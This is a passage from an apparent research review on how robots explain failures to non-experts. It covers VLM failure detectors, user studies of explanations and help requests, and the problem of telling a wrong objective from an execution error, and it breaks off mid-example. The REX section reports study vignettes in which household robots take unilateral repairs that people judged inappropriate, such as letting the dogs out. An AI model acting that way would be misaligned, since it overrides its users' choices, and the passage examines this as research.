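Suppose somebody asks for the red cup and the robot picks up the green one. AHA could correctly label this as taking the wrong object. But the policy may have mistaken green for red in poor light, ignored the color in the instruction, or learned from demonstrations in which people nearly always picked up the green cup. The images could be the same in all three cases, but the repair might be adding a lamp, rewording the request, or collecting new training data.

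Synthetic failures hide the gap between describing a failure and explaining its cause. When FailGen shifts a gripper to one side, that shift is the cause of the failure. When a learned policy reaches too far to the side, the cause is something it sensed or learned, and "the gripper moved with an offset" only describes the result. Real recordings don't necessarily fill the gap. People were steering the robot in 4,995 of ViFailback's 5,202 runs, so a model could not learn from those runs why a policy fails. The lists of failure types also have no category for a wrong objective.

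Pacaud and colleagues call Guardian's reasoning faithful because its final answer agreed with its written analysis in all 300 examples they checked. This shows that Guardian was consistent with itself, but its analysis could still be false. When Guardian was wrong, the first mistake was usually in its description of the pictures. A faithful explanation of the robot's failure would have to match what caused the robot to act as it did.

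A VLM may not report the cause of a failure even when the images show it. Bonin and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL 8B two frames from each of their failed attempts to open a locked door with two robot arms, and asked whether a particular hand had acted too late. They measured how often the model's answers ranked a late attempt above one in which the push was too weak, where 0.5 is chance. For the hand with the key, the result ranged from 0.47 to 0.98 depending on the question's wording.

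The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The classifier detected the late key hand with a score of 0.99 and the late pushing hand with 0.98, so the model contained the information but often didn't use it in its answers. When the researchers began by showing the model a successful attempt on the same door, its median score across the three wordings rose from 0.50 to 0.97 for the key hand and from 0.60 to 0.79 for the pushing hand.

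The robot's own joint readings could do the same job with far fewer resources, if they came from both arms. A force sensor on the pushing hand alone couldn't distinguish a late key from a stiff lock, and a robot that relied on it would push harder when it should have waited. These results depend on the regular timing of the simulated arms. When both arms started at random moments, neither the images nor the joint readings identified the late hand well.

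Navasardyan and colleagues describe several detectors that use the policy's internal state, including SAFE, which predicts from a VLA's internal activations whether the robot will fail while it is working. SAFE outputs a score without a reason that a person could act on. Detectors of this kind are also specific to the policy they monitor, whereas AHA or Guardian can be used on any robot with a camera pointed at it.

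## Whether explanations help non-experts find the fault

A VLM's explanation can match the reference answer and still be useless to the person dealing with the robot, so several groups have tested failure explanations on people. They measured four outcomes, and an explanation can improve one without improving the others.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | For the dropped pot |
|---|---|---|
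| Naming the cause | People pick or type the reason for the failure | The pot slipped out of the gripper |
| Choosing the remedy | People say what they would do about it | Fetch the pot, refill it and tighten the grip |
| Carrying out the remedy | People act, and the researchers check the result | A full pot stands on the burner |
| Liking or trusting the robot | People fill in rating scales | "The robot was competent": 5 out of 7 |

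A person who knows that a pot slipped from a robot's gripper may still hand it back, even though the gripper is too weak to hold it. A polite apology may also make people trust the robot more, even if they don't know what happened to the pot.

### What an explanation should contain

Das and colleagues tested which pieces of information people need. They recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them a simulated robot that had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They split the participants into five groups. If the object was hidden behind something, for example, the groups learned the following:

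| Group | What it learned |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Failed step | The robot couldn't find the object |
| Failed step and cause | The robot couldn't find the object because something was hiding it |
| Failed step and history | The robot finished scanning but couldn't find the object |
| Failed step, cause and history | The robot finished scanning but couldn't find the object because something was hiding it |

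Das and colleagues call the cause "context", since it usually comes from the robot's surroundings. "History" means the last step that succeeded.

Everyone first watched three successful runs. They then saw six failures without any explanation, one for each cause in the study, and tried to name the cause and a remedy. Finally, they saw twelve more failures, two for each cause, with whatever explanation their group received.

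The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). For a given cause, P is how often a person was right when they named it, and R is the share of the failures it caused that the person identified.

Suppose the object is hidden in two of the twelve failures, and a person answers "hidden" for four failures, including those two. Then P = 2/4, R = 2/2 and F1 = 0.67. Someone who answered "hidden" every time would also have R = 1, but their F1 would be only 0.29. Each person's result was the change in F1 from the six unexplained failures to the twelve later ones.

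People who were told the cause of a failure improved significantly more at naming it than people given no explanation, and more than people told only which step had failed. This is to be expected, because the explanation had just told them the answer.

Choosing a remedy is a better test, but the evidence there was weaker. People who were told the cause improved more than those given no explanation (p = 0.007), but the overall effect of including the cause was not statistically significant. Das and colleagues report no significant advantage for explanations that included the cause over those that only named the failed step.

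The evidence that history helps is even weaker. People who received it did better than people with no explanation, but they had also learned the failed step, so this comparison can't show what the history added. Its overall effect on choosing remedies was not significant (p = 0.25), though each group had only 13 to 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Das and colleagues nevertheless recommend including both the cause and the history, the combination that gave the highest scores.

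Their earlier study offers better evidence that knowing the cause helps people choose a remedy. In *Explainable AI for System Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020) divided 45 online participants into three groups, which were given no explanation, the failed step, or the failed step and its cause. People who were told the cause chose the right remedy significantly more often than either of the other groups. Those told only the failed step found it easier to settle on a remedy than those given no explanation. Both studies used the same robot and task, so they don't independently confirm each other.

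The task in the 2021 study was easier than a real repair. Every failure had exactly one cause and one remedy, and the robot's plan was always sound. Participants also learned their score after each of the twelve explained failures. Since each cause came up twice, a person could connect a phrase such as "hidden from view" with the remedy that had scored well the first time, whereas a homeowner may see a particular failure only once.

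Das and colleagues also excluded 10 of the 80 participants because they had diagnosed all six unexplained failures correctly and so were probably not novices. The results therefore describe only people who got at least one of them wrong.

### When a true explanation misleads

Naming the failed step without its cause can do more harm than the studies by Das and colleagues suggest. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, had 186 online participants watch videos of a real robot that had to pick up a screw from a bin and place it in a caddy, a small container for parts. In one video the bin was empty, in another somebody moved the bin while the robot was working, and in the third the caddy was out of reach. Each person saw all three failures, each with a different kind of message:

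- A bare notice that the robot could not complete its task.
- A reactive explanation, which came after the failure and named the failed step. For example, the robot could not pick up the screw because it was not able to detect a screw.
- A proactive explanation, which came before the robot attempted the step. The robot kept checking the assumptions its task depended on, and when one turned out to be false, it gave that as the reason it would fail.

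Participants then picked the cause from a list.

| Failure | Correct after a bare notice | Correct after a reactive explanation | Correct after a proactive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The reactive explanations barely helped. When the bin was empty, 52% of the people who received one concluded that the robot had failed to detect screws that were in the bin, compared with 5% of those who got a bare notice. The explanation was true, since the robot had detected no screw, but it would have led half the people who heard it to check the camera when they should have refilled the bin.

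People were also more confident in their answers after a reactive explanation (an average of 5.72 out of 7) than after a bare notice (5.21), but their answers about the moved bin were no more accurate.

LeMasurier and colleagues recommend proactive explanations, but their study can't separate the effect of timing from that of content, because only the early explanation stated the cause. Content probably matters more for diagnosis, since every explanation in the studies by Das and colleagues came after the failure, and people still did better when the explanation included the cause.

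More specific descriptions may help further. The explanation "hidden from view" leaves out what is hiding the object. Das and Chernova (2021), in *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, used a scene graph to collect the positions and attributes of nearby objects, and a ranking method to select the details relevant to the failure. An explanation might then be that the mug is behind the tall blue box. People given these descriptions were significantly better at identifying failures and helping the robot recover than people given the context-based explanations from the earlier work. The software also selected the details automatically, whereas the earlier work required people to annotate the context by hand.

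### Explanations written by a neural network

Das and colleagues also trained a neural network to write the explanations that included both cause and history. It has two parts, an encoder that reads information about the scene and a decoder that writes the sentence:

1. The encoder reads the names of the objects near the robot one at a time. After each name xᵢ, it updates a running summary, hᵢ = GRU(xᵢ, hᵢ₋₁). A GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a small network that learns how much of the old summary to keep.
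2. The program adds the name of the object the robot wants and a set of measurements. These include the robot's speed, its distance from the object, the distances between the object and its neighbors, and the status of each action.
3. The decoder produces one word at a time, based on the previous word and the parts of the input it weights most heavily, until it produces an end marker.

The researchers trained the network on 60 simulated failures in a kitchen, then had it explain 12 in an office. This was a mild test of how well it worked in new surroundings, because the task stayed the same and each kitchen object had a counterpart in the office. They counted an explanation as correct only if it matched the intended sentence exactly. Ten trained versions of the network averaged 82% correct.

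Some of the network's errors would matter for repair. It often confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to its neighbors. It also sometimes attributed a failure to the object's position when the fault was in the robot's controller, so a person might rearrange the table without fixing the problem.

In a second user study, Das and colleagues analyzed answers from 41 people, who saw the office failures with no explanation, a hand-written explanation or one from the network. The network's explanations helped people name the cause (p = 0.0005 against no explanation). Their improvement in choosing a remedy narrowly missed significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.06), while the improvement from hand-written explanations was just significant (p = 0.04).

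The scores did not differ significantly, but groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to establish Das and colleagues' conclusion that the network's explanations were as effective as the hand-written ones. The researchers also chose the best of the ten versions by its performance on the same office failures that participants then saw, so its explanations were probably more accurate than they would have been in another building.

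### When people have to act

Everyone in these studies answered questions about a robot on a screen. But in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people stocked a shelf with a physical robot. None of them had worked with one before. The robot failed at some objects because they didn't fit its gripper, were too heavy to carry or belonged on a part of the shelf it couldn't reach. Each time, it shook its head, explained the problem and asked for help, and the person had to finish the job.

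The shortest explanation named only the failed step, as in "I can't place the object". The middle one added the cause. The longest added the last successful step as well, and made the request more specific. Repairs in the first of four rounds went as follows:

| Failure | Successful repairs after the shortest explanation | Successful repairs after the longest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 11 of 11 | 33 of 33 |
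| Carrying | 9 of 11 | 32 of 33 |
| Placing | 2 of 11 | 20 of 33 |

When a box doesn't fit in the gripper, people can easily see the problem and fix it by picking up the box. The placing failure was harder to understand. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people knew the robot couldn't place the object but didn't know that the lower shelf was the problem, so they put the object on the upper shelf, which wasn't the repair the task required.

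Practice alone didn't correct this mistake. In the third round and again in the fourth, only 2 of the 11 people who kept getting the shortest explanation placed the object correctly, compared with 8 of the 11 who kept getting the longest one.

These numbers overstate how much the explanation itself helped, because the longest version also asked the person to use the part of the shelf that the robot couldn't reach. The middle version gave the same cause but only asked the person to place the object, and 4 or 5 of the 11 people who received it succeeded in the later rounds. Both the cause and the more specific request may have contributed, but groups of 11 are too small to estimate how much each did.

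More information did not always lead to better repairs. When an object was too heavy to carry, only 6 of 11 people succeeded after the middle explanation, compared with 9 after the shortest. The three-person difference could be due to chance, but people given the middle explanation also took significantly longer. Khanna and colleagues think the extra information hindered them, but that doesn't explain why the longest explanation, which contained even more, worked best.

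The study also tested whether a robot can say less once people have learned what to do. One group heard the longest explanation in the first round and the shortest from then on. In the later rounds, 4 to 7 of its 11 members placed the object correctly, more than in the group that heard only the shortest explanation, though not significantly more. Another group's explanations got shorter every round until the robot only shook its head. The group's success rate then fell, most clearly for placing. A robot could probably shorten a familiar explanation, but dropping it altogether after three rounds seems premature.

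### Visible and hidden faults

These studies suggest that explanations help most when people can't work out the fault by looking. Das and colleagues distinguished external failures, such as an object out of reach, from internal ones, such as a malfunctioning controller, which leave no visible trace in the room. People given the fullest explanation were significantly better than people given none at naming the cause of both kinds of failure, but they were significantly better at choosing a remedy only for internal failures. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers didn't test whether the benefit differed between the two kinds.

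People can also miss a fault that is visible. In the videos that LeMasurier and colleagues used, viewers could see somebody move the bin, and 59% named the cause after a notice with no explanation. The proactive explanation raised this only to 73%. The distance between the robot and the caddy was also visible, but few people know how far a robot's arm can reach. For this fault, the same kind of explanation raised correct answers from 33% to 81%.

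Wang and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested RONAR's narrations on 24 people. Participants looked at recordings of four failures from a task in which the robot had to put a cup in a sink. They typed when each failure had happened and why, using a different display each time:

- video alone
- video with all the sensor readings
- selected key frames
- the same key frames with RONAR's narration

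The sensor readings made people no more accurate than video alone, so a homeowner with the whole log may be no better off than one who watched the robot. People using the narration were about as accurate as those with plain video but considerably faster. Some of the failures were easy to spot, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, which left little room for the narration to improve accuracy. The study used only four failures, so a different selection could also change the result.

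The faults that people most need explained are often hard for software to diagnose too. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) reports that the cause of a failed grasp is recorded inside the robot and is largely invisible. When models diagnosed failures from the robot's sensor evidence, three of them abstained on nearly every failure and three named a cause for nearly every one. None did better than always guessing the most common cause.

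Das and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their main study because they had created the failures and could write correct explanations for them. Their results show how much people gain from correct explanations of hidden faults. The gain would be smaller if the explanations were often guesses.

### Trusting a robot without understanding it

Many studies of failure explanations measure only what people think of the robot or its message. For example, *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) asked 162 people online about their trust and satisfaction when a robot explained itself or tried to fix a problem on its own. Such ratings matter to a company that wants people to keep using its robots, but they are a poor measure of whether an explanation helps people find the fault.

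In the first round of the study by Khanna and colleagues, satisfaction with the explanation did not differ significantly between the three versions. People who got the shortest version were about as satisfied as everyone else, although 9 of the 11 had failed to put the object where it belonged. They presumably didn't know they had made a mistake.

People can also come to trust a robot more without learning anything about the fault that would help them repair it. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve tangram puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze, failed to grasp a piece or put a piece in the wrong place. In one condition, the robot ignored its failure. In another, it apologized and said that something might have gone wrong, without saying what. In a third, it described the failure accurately and, if it had misplaced or failed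 to grasp a piece, tried to correct the problem. People rated the robot as more trustworthy and intelligent in both conditions where it acknowledged the failure than in the one where it ignored it.

People may regain confidence in a robot without an explanation. Violette and colleagues gave none in their study of the robot that was supposed to throw away a bottle. Fumbling the bottle lowered the robot's perceived reliability by an average of 3.4 points on a scale from −5 to 5, but people saw it as reliable again after watching it succeed. So if trust recovers after a robot explains a failure, the explanation may not be the reason.

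People's preferences are equally uninformative about which explanation a failure calls for. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a study of a robot that fetched medical items, 63.9% of users wanted the robot to tell them openly about its failure. Users' preferences did not vary significantly with the type of failure. In the shelf-stocking study, by contrast, the type of failure largely determined whether a longer explanation made any difference.

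*Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures* (Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing the content of explanations, but still measured what people believed about them. The robot explained its failures through speech, a picture of what it had detected and a written plan. In some versions these contradicted each other, for instance when the robot said it couldn't find the television but the picture showed that it had detected one. How well the parts fitted together affected the 74 participants' views on whether the explanation was correct and sufficient, but not their answers on whether something had gone wrong. This suggests that people notice some contradictions, but the researchers did not score whether anyone had identified the real cause.

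### How much rests on clips

The best evidence on diagnosis comes from people watching videos or animations online. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024) partly repeated an online study in person, with 24 people and a different robot, and found consistent results. This provides some reassurance about the online method, but the questions were about impressions, such as how unexpected the robot's behavior seemed and whether its explanation was concise (Ngo, 2024, *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation*). The results don't establish that people diagnose a failure equally well on a screen and in person.

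A person in a kitchen may need an explanation less than somebody with three still pictures, because they can walk around the robot, look behind the box or nudge the mug and see what happens. But they may need one more if they were in another room when the pot fell. Participants in the diagnosis studies also knew that they were looking at failures and had little else to do, whereas many people in the study by Violette and colleagues didn't notice that the robot had thrown away the wrong object.

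The participants weren't always typical non-experts. In the study by LeMasurier and colleagues, 55 of the 186 agreed at least slightly that they were experienced with robots. Khanna and colleagues recruited on a university campus, and their participants were 27 years old on average. An older person with a new household robot might find the same explanations harder to use.

The experiments also covered a narrow range of failures. In those by Das, LeMasurier, Khanna and their colleagues, the robot had a workable plan but something stopped it from carrying out a step. Pramanick and Tabatabaei and their colleagues did include planning errors, such as a robot that looked in the rack for a plate that was in the sink, but they measured beliefs and trust. So it is unclear whether a non-expert given an explanation of the wrong-burner run would find the mistake in the plan.

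## How a person's repair follows from the robot's message

Suppose a robot assembling a table can't reach one of the legs. It could give an explanation, such as "The leg is out of my reach", or make a request, such as "Hand me the white leg on the table". It might also use a spare leg and then report the repair to the person.

These messages differ in who has to know the remedy:

| Message | Who works out the remedy | Who carries it out | How it can go wrong |
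|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The person | Usually the person | The person knows the cause but picks the wrong remedy |
| Request | The robot | The person | The person misunderstands the words, or the robot asks for the wrong thing |
| Report | The robot | The robot | The person didn't want that repair |

Robots often combine them. In the shelf-stocking study by Khanna and colleagues, the longest explanation came with a specific request.

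A request lets someone who knows nothing about robots help quickly, but how much it helps depends on how well the robot has diagnosed the failure. Most people could immediately act on "Please put the pot back in my gripper," but if the gripper is too weak to hold the pot, the request would give them no reason to check the gripper.

### Choosing the words of a request

In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014), a team of small robots assembled IKEA tables and asked a person for help when they got stuck. *Recovering from Failure by Asking for Help* (Knepper, Tellex and colleagues, 2015) is a journal article on the same approach.

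The robots followed a 48-step plan. Each step had conditions that had to be true before and after it, such as a robot holding a leg. Motion-capture cameras tracked every robot, person and part, and an unmet condition counted as a failure. Software then used a prepared model of what people can do to find an action a person could take to restore the condition, such as handing over a particular leg.

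The remaining problem was how to word the request. A robot that follows spoken commands starts with a sentence and looks for the action it describes. Inverse semantics runs this process in reverse. The robot starts with the action it needs, a\*, and looks for the sentence Λ that gives a listener the best chance of choosing that action:

p(a\* | Φ, Λ, M) = Σ p(Φ | Γ, Λ, M) over every Γ that contains a\* ÷ Σ p(Φ | Γ′, Λ, M) over every possible Γ′

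M is the robot's model of the scene. Γ is one interpretation of the sentence, which matches its phrases to particular objects and actions, and Φ means that every phrase fits its match. The formula adds up how well the sentence fits each of the intended interpretations, then divides by the same sum over all interpretations.

Suppose there are two white legs, one on a black table and one on the floor, and the robot needs the one on the table. With invented numbers for the fit, the calculation looks like this:

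| Sentence | Fit to the leg on the table | Fit to the leg on the floor | Chance of getting the right leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the white leg" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 ÷ 1.80 = 0.50 |
| "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.81 ÷ 0.90 = 0.90 |

The robot chooses the longer sentence. A simpler method, which Tellex and colleagues call S1, scores a sentence only by how well it fits the leg the robot needs, so the shorter one would win (0.90 against 0.81). Each added phrase multiplies the fit by a number no greater than 1, so adding detail never raises the S1 score. Under the full method, S2, the robot must work out every way a listener might interpret each sentence. This is slow, so the robot uses S2 only on the sentences that scored best under S1.

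Tellex and colleagues first tested the requests online. People saw a picture of a scene and a request, then chose which of five videos showed the right response.

| Request | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21.0% |
| Template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47.0% |
| S1 | 52.3% |
| S2 | 64.3% |
| Written by the researchers | 94.0% |

Modeling the listener clearly helped, but people still misunderstood about a third of the S2 requests. Many confused "near the black table" with "under the black table", for example. The gap between 64.3% and 94.0% shows how much better the wording could have been.

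In a second study, 16 people worked on a separate assembly task and helped the robots when asked. Half heard only "Please help me" and half heard S2 requests. The S2 group made no errors in 77.6% of its repairs, compared with 57.1% for the other group. It also completed 80% of repairs within the 60-second limit, compared with 70.3%. This second difference was not statistically significant, probably because people could keep trying until something worked.

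About half of the 102 requests asked the person to hand a part to a robot, which people found difficult even after practice. Tellex and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead ask the person to put the part on the ground nearby. A good request therefore asks for something the person can manage and describes it clearly.

The formula also models every listener the same way. Ekpo and colleagues adapted S1 and S2 to choose among requests that people had written for their browser game. With the requests S1 chose, players who had labels and maps succeeded 87.5% of the time and players without them 25%. With S2's choices, both groups succeeded 62.5% of the time. Each method chose only eight requests, so the exact figures mean little, but they illustrate that a request suited to an average listener can be worse for a well-informed one.

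Describing what things look like may avoid much of this trade-off. In one of the game's tasks, players had to connect two robot parts with made-up names such as "Vornak". Players without labels succeeded 7.3% of the time when requests gave only the names, and 57.9% of the time when requests also described the parts' color or shape. Players with labels did about as well either way (88.9% with names only, 93.6% with descriptions added). The writers chose their own wording, so the requests with descriptions may also have been better in other ways.

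LLMs haven't solved the problem either. Ekpo and colleagues had three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, write requests for the same game. Players with the extra information succeeded 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for players without it. The researchers didn't test whether the models would do better if told to write for a novice.

### Repairing first and explaining afterwards

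A robot that makes a repair itself doesn't need the person to understand a request, but it may do something the person dislikes. In REX, Lee and colleagues studied this with short stories about a household robot that can't do exactly what it was told. In one, a person asks the robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else in the household is painting the counter and has told the robot not to use it. The robot puts them on the kitchen table instead.

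Each of the 162 online participants judged four versions of one story:

| What the robot did | Answers calling its action appropriate |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with no explanation | 24.6% |
| Made a repair and named the type of conflict | 47.5% |
| Made a repair and gave the reason for the conflict | 67.9% |
| Made a repair and gave the reasons for the conflict and for its choice of repair | 76.5% |

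The last three versions had the same repair but different explanations, so the reasons seem to have made people more willing to accept what the robot had done. In the online study, every version with a repair also had an explanation, so the study can't show how much people valued the repair by itself.

Reasons were not always enough. In three of the six stories, between 11% and 23.4% of people thought the repair was inappropriate. The other three stories drew more objections:

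- A robot that couldn't walk the dogs opened the back door and let them out (65%).
- A robot that couldn't go outside to pick flowers for the dining room took them from the living room vase (51.9%).
- A robot that wasn't allowed to clean the kitchen table cleaned the counter instead, because it had learned the user's routine (37%).

Lee and colleagues identified the risks as safety, complexity (extra work or cost for the user) and privacy. They then interviewed 24 people, eight for each type of risk, who had gone through similar stories with a physical robot.

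| Risk | Called it severe | What people tended to want the robot to do | What they wanted it to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7 of 8 | Stop and consult them | The conflict and the options, in detail and at once |
| Complexity | 5 of 8 | Go ahead only if the consequences were minor | A summary for minor consequences, and details with alternatives for serious ones |
| Privacy | 4 of 8 | Go ahead within limits they had set | Where its information came from and what the privacy risk was |

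People tolerated a robot sorting toys wrongly, because the room was mostly tidy afterwards, but not a robot spilling the groceries while trying to open a door. They wanted that robot to stop and call them instead.

The timing of the message therefore depends on how much harm a bad repair would do. A report afterward is good enough when the person can easily undo the result, as with groceries on the wrong table, but it is too late when the dogs may already have run into the road. These preferences come from a small number of people reacting to stories, and Lee and colleagues note that people might respond differently to real failures.

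A robot could also try to predict what kind of response a particular person wants. In *REPAIR-Bench*, Pioldi, Batra and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to do this from conversations with a robotic hospital cart. The options included an apology with a clarification, step-by-step guidance and handing over to a human colleague. The model's suggestions included something the person wanted 76% of the time, but its F1 score was only 0.32, so it also suggested many responses people hadn't asked for or missed ones they had. The conversations came from *RFM-HRI*, in which people became less confused but more frustrated as failures continued. By the fourth failure, people may want the robot to work more than they want another explanation.

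### How the person's answer gets back to the robot

After a physical fix, the person may not need to tell the robot anything. The furniture robots kept checking the unmet condition. If it became true within 60 seconds, they thanked the person and continued; otherwise they moved on to another part of the assembly. The checking depended on cameras that could track every part. A kitchen robot could probably detect that somebody had put the pot back on the stove, but not that they had dried its handle.

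A person can also answer in words. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) presents ARCHITECT, a system in which an LLM writes a robot's control code from a spoken or typed instruction. The system asks the person for a correction when it detects a failure or when an attempt ends. The LLM turns the answer into a rule or a piece of code and uses it the next time it writes a program. Liu and colleagues' correction planner gives the explanation directly to an LLM instead of to a person. Both approaches need a robot that acts on written code or a plan, unlike the VLAs that barely responded to Park and colleagues' corrections.

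Sometimes the person takes over the robot. Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Mental Workload through On-Demand Human Assistance for Physical Action Failures*, tested this with a framework called REPAIR, which is unrelated to REPAIR-Bench. An LLM planned for two robots that collected trash, one with an arm and one that carried a box. The process after a failure was as follows:

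1. The robot with the arm fails to navigate, detect an object, pick it up or place it.
2. The LLM writes a message that gives the problem and asks for help. For instance, it might report that it couldn't detect an object and ask the operator to put it in the box.
3. The LLM pauses its plan, and the operator controls the robot remotely through a headset.
4. The operator tells the LLM what they did, and it plans the remaining steps from there.

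Without the operator's report, the LLM's plan would be out of date and might send the robot to pick up a bottle that was already in the box.

Twelve people tried three ways of running the robots, with six pieces of trash and 25 minutes each time:

| Control | Average pieces collected | Easy pieces | Difficult pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person operates both robots throughout | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| REPAIR | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
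| Robots replan without help | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without help, the robots tended to repeat the step that had failed, and they sometimes dropped an object without detecting it. REPAIR did significantly better, but it did worse than full remote control on the difficult pieces. One reason was that some people typed instructions the robot couldn't use when they needed to take over, even though the message had described what had to happen.

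Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't show that REPAIR reduced mental workload. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the three ways of running the robots, and none of the direct comparisons between REPAIR and full remote control was significant. Participants did say REPAIR was less tiring, and a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference.

A correction is more useful if the robot can apply it again later. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) describes a system called MEMO, which lets a person interrupt the robot at any time and say what it is doing wrong. A language model rewrites the comment, removes details that apply only to the current task and tries to find a more general lesson. MEMO stores the result with the action and objects involved so the robot can retrieve it in a similar situation.

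There is evidence that such lessons can carry over to new tasks. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023) tested DROC on tabletop tasks. This system extracts knowledge from people's corrections, including their preferences, the robot's limits and facts about the scene, and retrieves whatever seems relevant to a new task. It needed fewer corrections than all the systems it was compared with, including in settings it hadn't encountered before, but people still had to correct it sometimes.

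A lesson can also be too narrow. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which studies corrections that change what the robot gives weight to, points out that a correction may work immediately but leave problems that appear only when the surroundings change.

What the robot can learn also depends on its message. After the wrong-burner run, it could ask, "Please move the pot to the second burner." The person would do so and the water would boil, but the robot would learn nothing for next time. If it instead explained that it had put the pot on one burner and lit another, the person might answer, "Always light the burner under the pot," a rule that would work for any pot on any stove.

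Some robots learn from a demonstration instead. idw's *"Self-reflective" robot recognizes its limitations* (2026) reports on a VLA-controlled robot from the Technical University of Munich that stops when it is unsure. A researcher then guides it through the movement. The system stores what it learns in an adapter, a separate addition to the model, so that new skills don't overwrite old ones. Concentrating on situations where the robot is unsure cut the training required by up to 20%. Knowing when the robot needs help, but not why, may be enough for a researcher who can guide the arm, but a homeowner might not know which part of the task caused the problem.

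### Whether better recovery makes explanations unnecessary

If robots learn to fix their own failures, people might no longer need explanations. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed attempts at tasks from 12 benchmarks in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, controlled robots by writing out the numbers for each movement. The model corrected 57.7% of its failed actions before the attempt ended, and half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action. An explanation would mostly just interrupt people when a robot drops a pot and picks it up again a moment later.

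The model often failed to recover. Attempts with one or two failed actions succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 75.1% for attempts with none, and the model recovered from poor alignment less often than from a bad grasp. But these are limits of current robots, as is the complete failure of the unaided robots in the study by Hasegawa and colleagues, which used a model from April 2025 as the planner. These limits are only a temporary reason to keep explanations.

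The need for permission is a more lasting reason for robots to explain their failures. A more capable robot could open the back door for the dogs more smoothly, but people would object just as much. Someone has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and for that they need to know what went wrong. People can give some permissions in advance, as the participants in REX wanted to do for privacy, so the robot would ask fewer questions. But they can't write a rule for every conflict, and the robot would still have to explain new ones.

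Another reason is that a robot can recover from a failure without removing its cause. If a worn finger pad lets the pot slip every morning, the robot might pick it up, refill it and finish the job each time. Its task completion rate would be perfect, and the person would see only that the water took longer to boil. They wouldn't know to replace the pad until the robot could no longer compensate. A brief report after each recovery, or after several similar ones, would let them replace it earlier.

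Robots will also sometimes have to ask what people want, although a good guess is often enough. In one of the REX stories, someone asks for "a drink" and the robot chooses one based on that person's habits. Only 18% of people thought this was inappropriate. Guessing is riskier when a mistake has serious consequences or is hard to notice.

Automatic recovery doesn't help if the robot doesn't detect a failure. In the analysis by Du and colleagues, the model wrote down what it intended before each action, and a second copy of the model judged the action against that intention. Only 0.2% of failed actions involved the wrong object, order or category. This result is impressive, but it shows only that the robot nearly always did what it intended. The check doesn't test whether the intention was right, so the robot with the brimming pot would also pass.

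## Telling a wrong objective from an execution error

A robot can do exactly what it intended and still fail the person. Anyone who wants to repair it needs to know whether the intention or the execution was at fault, and that depends on four things:

- G*, the outcomes the person would accept
- G, the outcomes that would satisfy the robot's objective
- p, the outcome the robot's plan leads to if every step works
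- o, the outcome that occurs

A failure means that o lies outside G*. The three boil-water runs fail in different ways:

| Kind of failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | p is in G but not in G* | The robot aims for a full pot, and the person wanted two cups |
| Planning error | G matches G*, but p is not in G | The pot goes on the fourth burner, and the second is lit |
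| Execution error | G matches G* and p is in G, but o is not in G* | The robot drops the pot on the way to the stove |

A run can contain more than one of these errors. For example, a robot that aims for a full pot may also drop it. Liu and colleagues separate only planning and execution errors, and take G* as given. Those two are hard to tell apart in a VLA with no written plan, because there is no p to inspect.

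The outcome alone doesn't identify the kind of failure. A pot might be full to the brim because the robot's objective was to fill it, because the plan left the tap on for 30 seconds when 10 would do, or because the gripper slipped while turning the tap off. The pot looks the same in each case, but the repair might be to tell the robot how much water to boil, shorten the tap time in the plan, or replace a finger pad on the gripper.

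Watching a robot for longer doesn't necessarily show whether its objective or its execution is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior can't be split uniquely into an objective and a way of pursuing it. For any behavior and any objective, some planner, perhaps an absurd one, turns that objective into that behavior. They also argued that choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem, because an account in which the agent has the opposite objective and always chooses badly is about as simple as the sensible one.

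That work was about human preferences, but the same reasoning applies to a robot that an observer can only watch. The observer has to add assumptions about how the robot is likely to go wrong. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by reading the robot's written goal, but a policy learned from demonstrations may not have one.

### The mug and the glass

Suppose a person asks a robot for the mug, and it brings the glass. To use invented numbers, the person thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the robot has the wrong objective, perhaps because people in its training data usually wanted the glass, and a 0.7 chance that it made an execution error.

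A robot that is after the glass will bring it nearly every time, say with probability 0.9. A robot that is after the mug and makes an execution error is more likely to drop the mug or return with nothing, so it brings the glass with probability 0.15. Bayes' rule then gives

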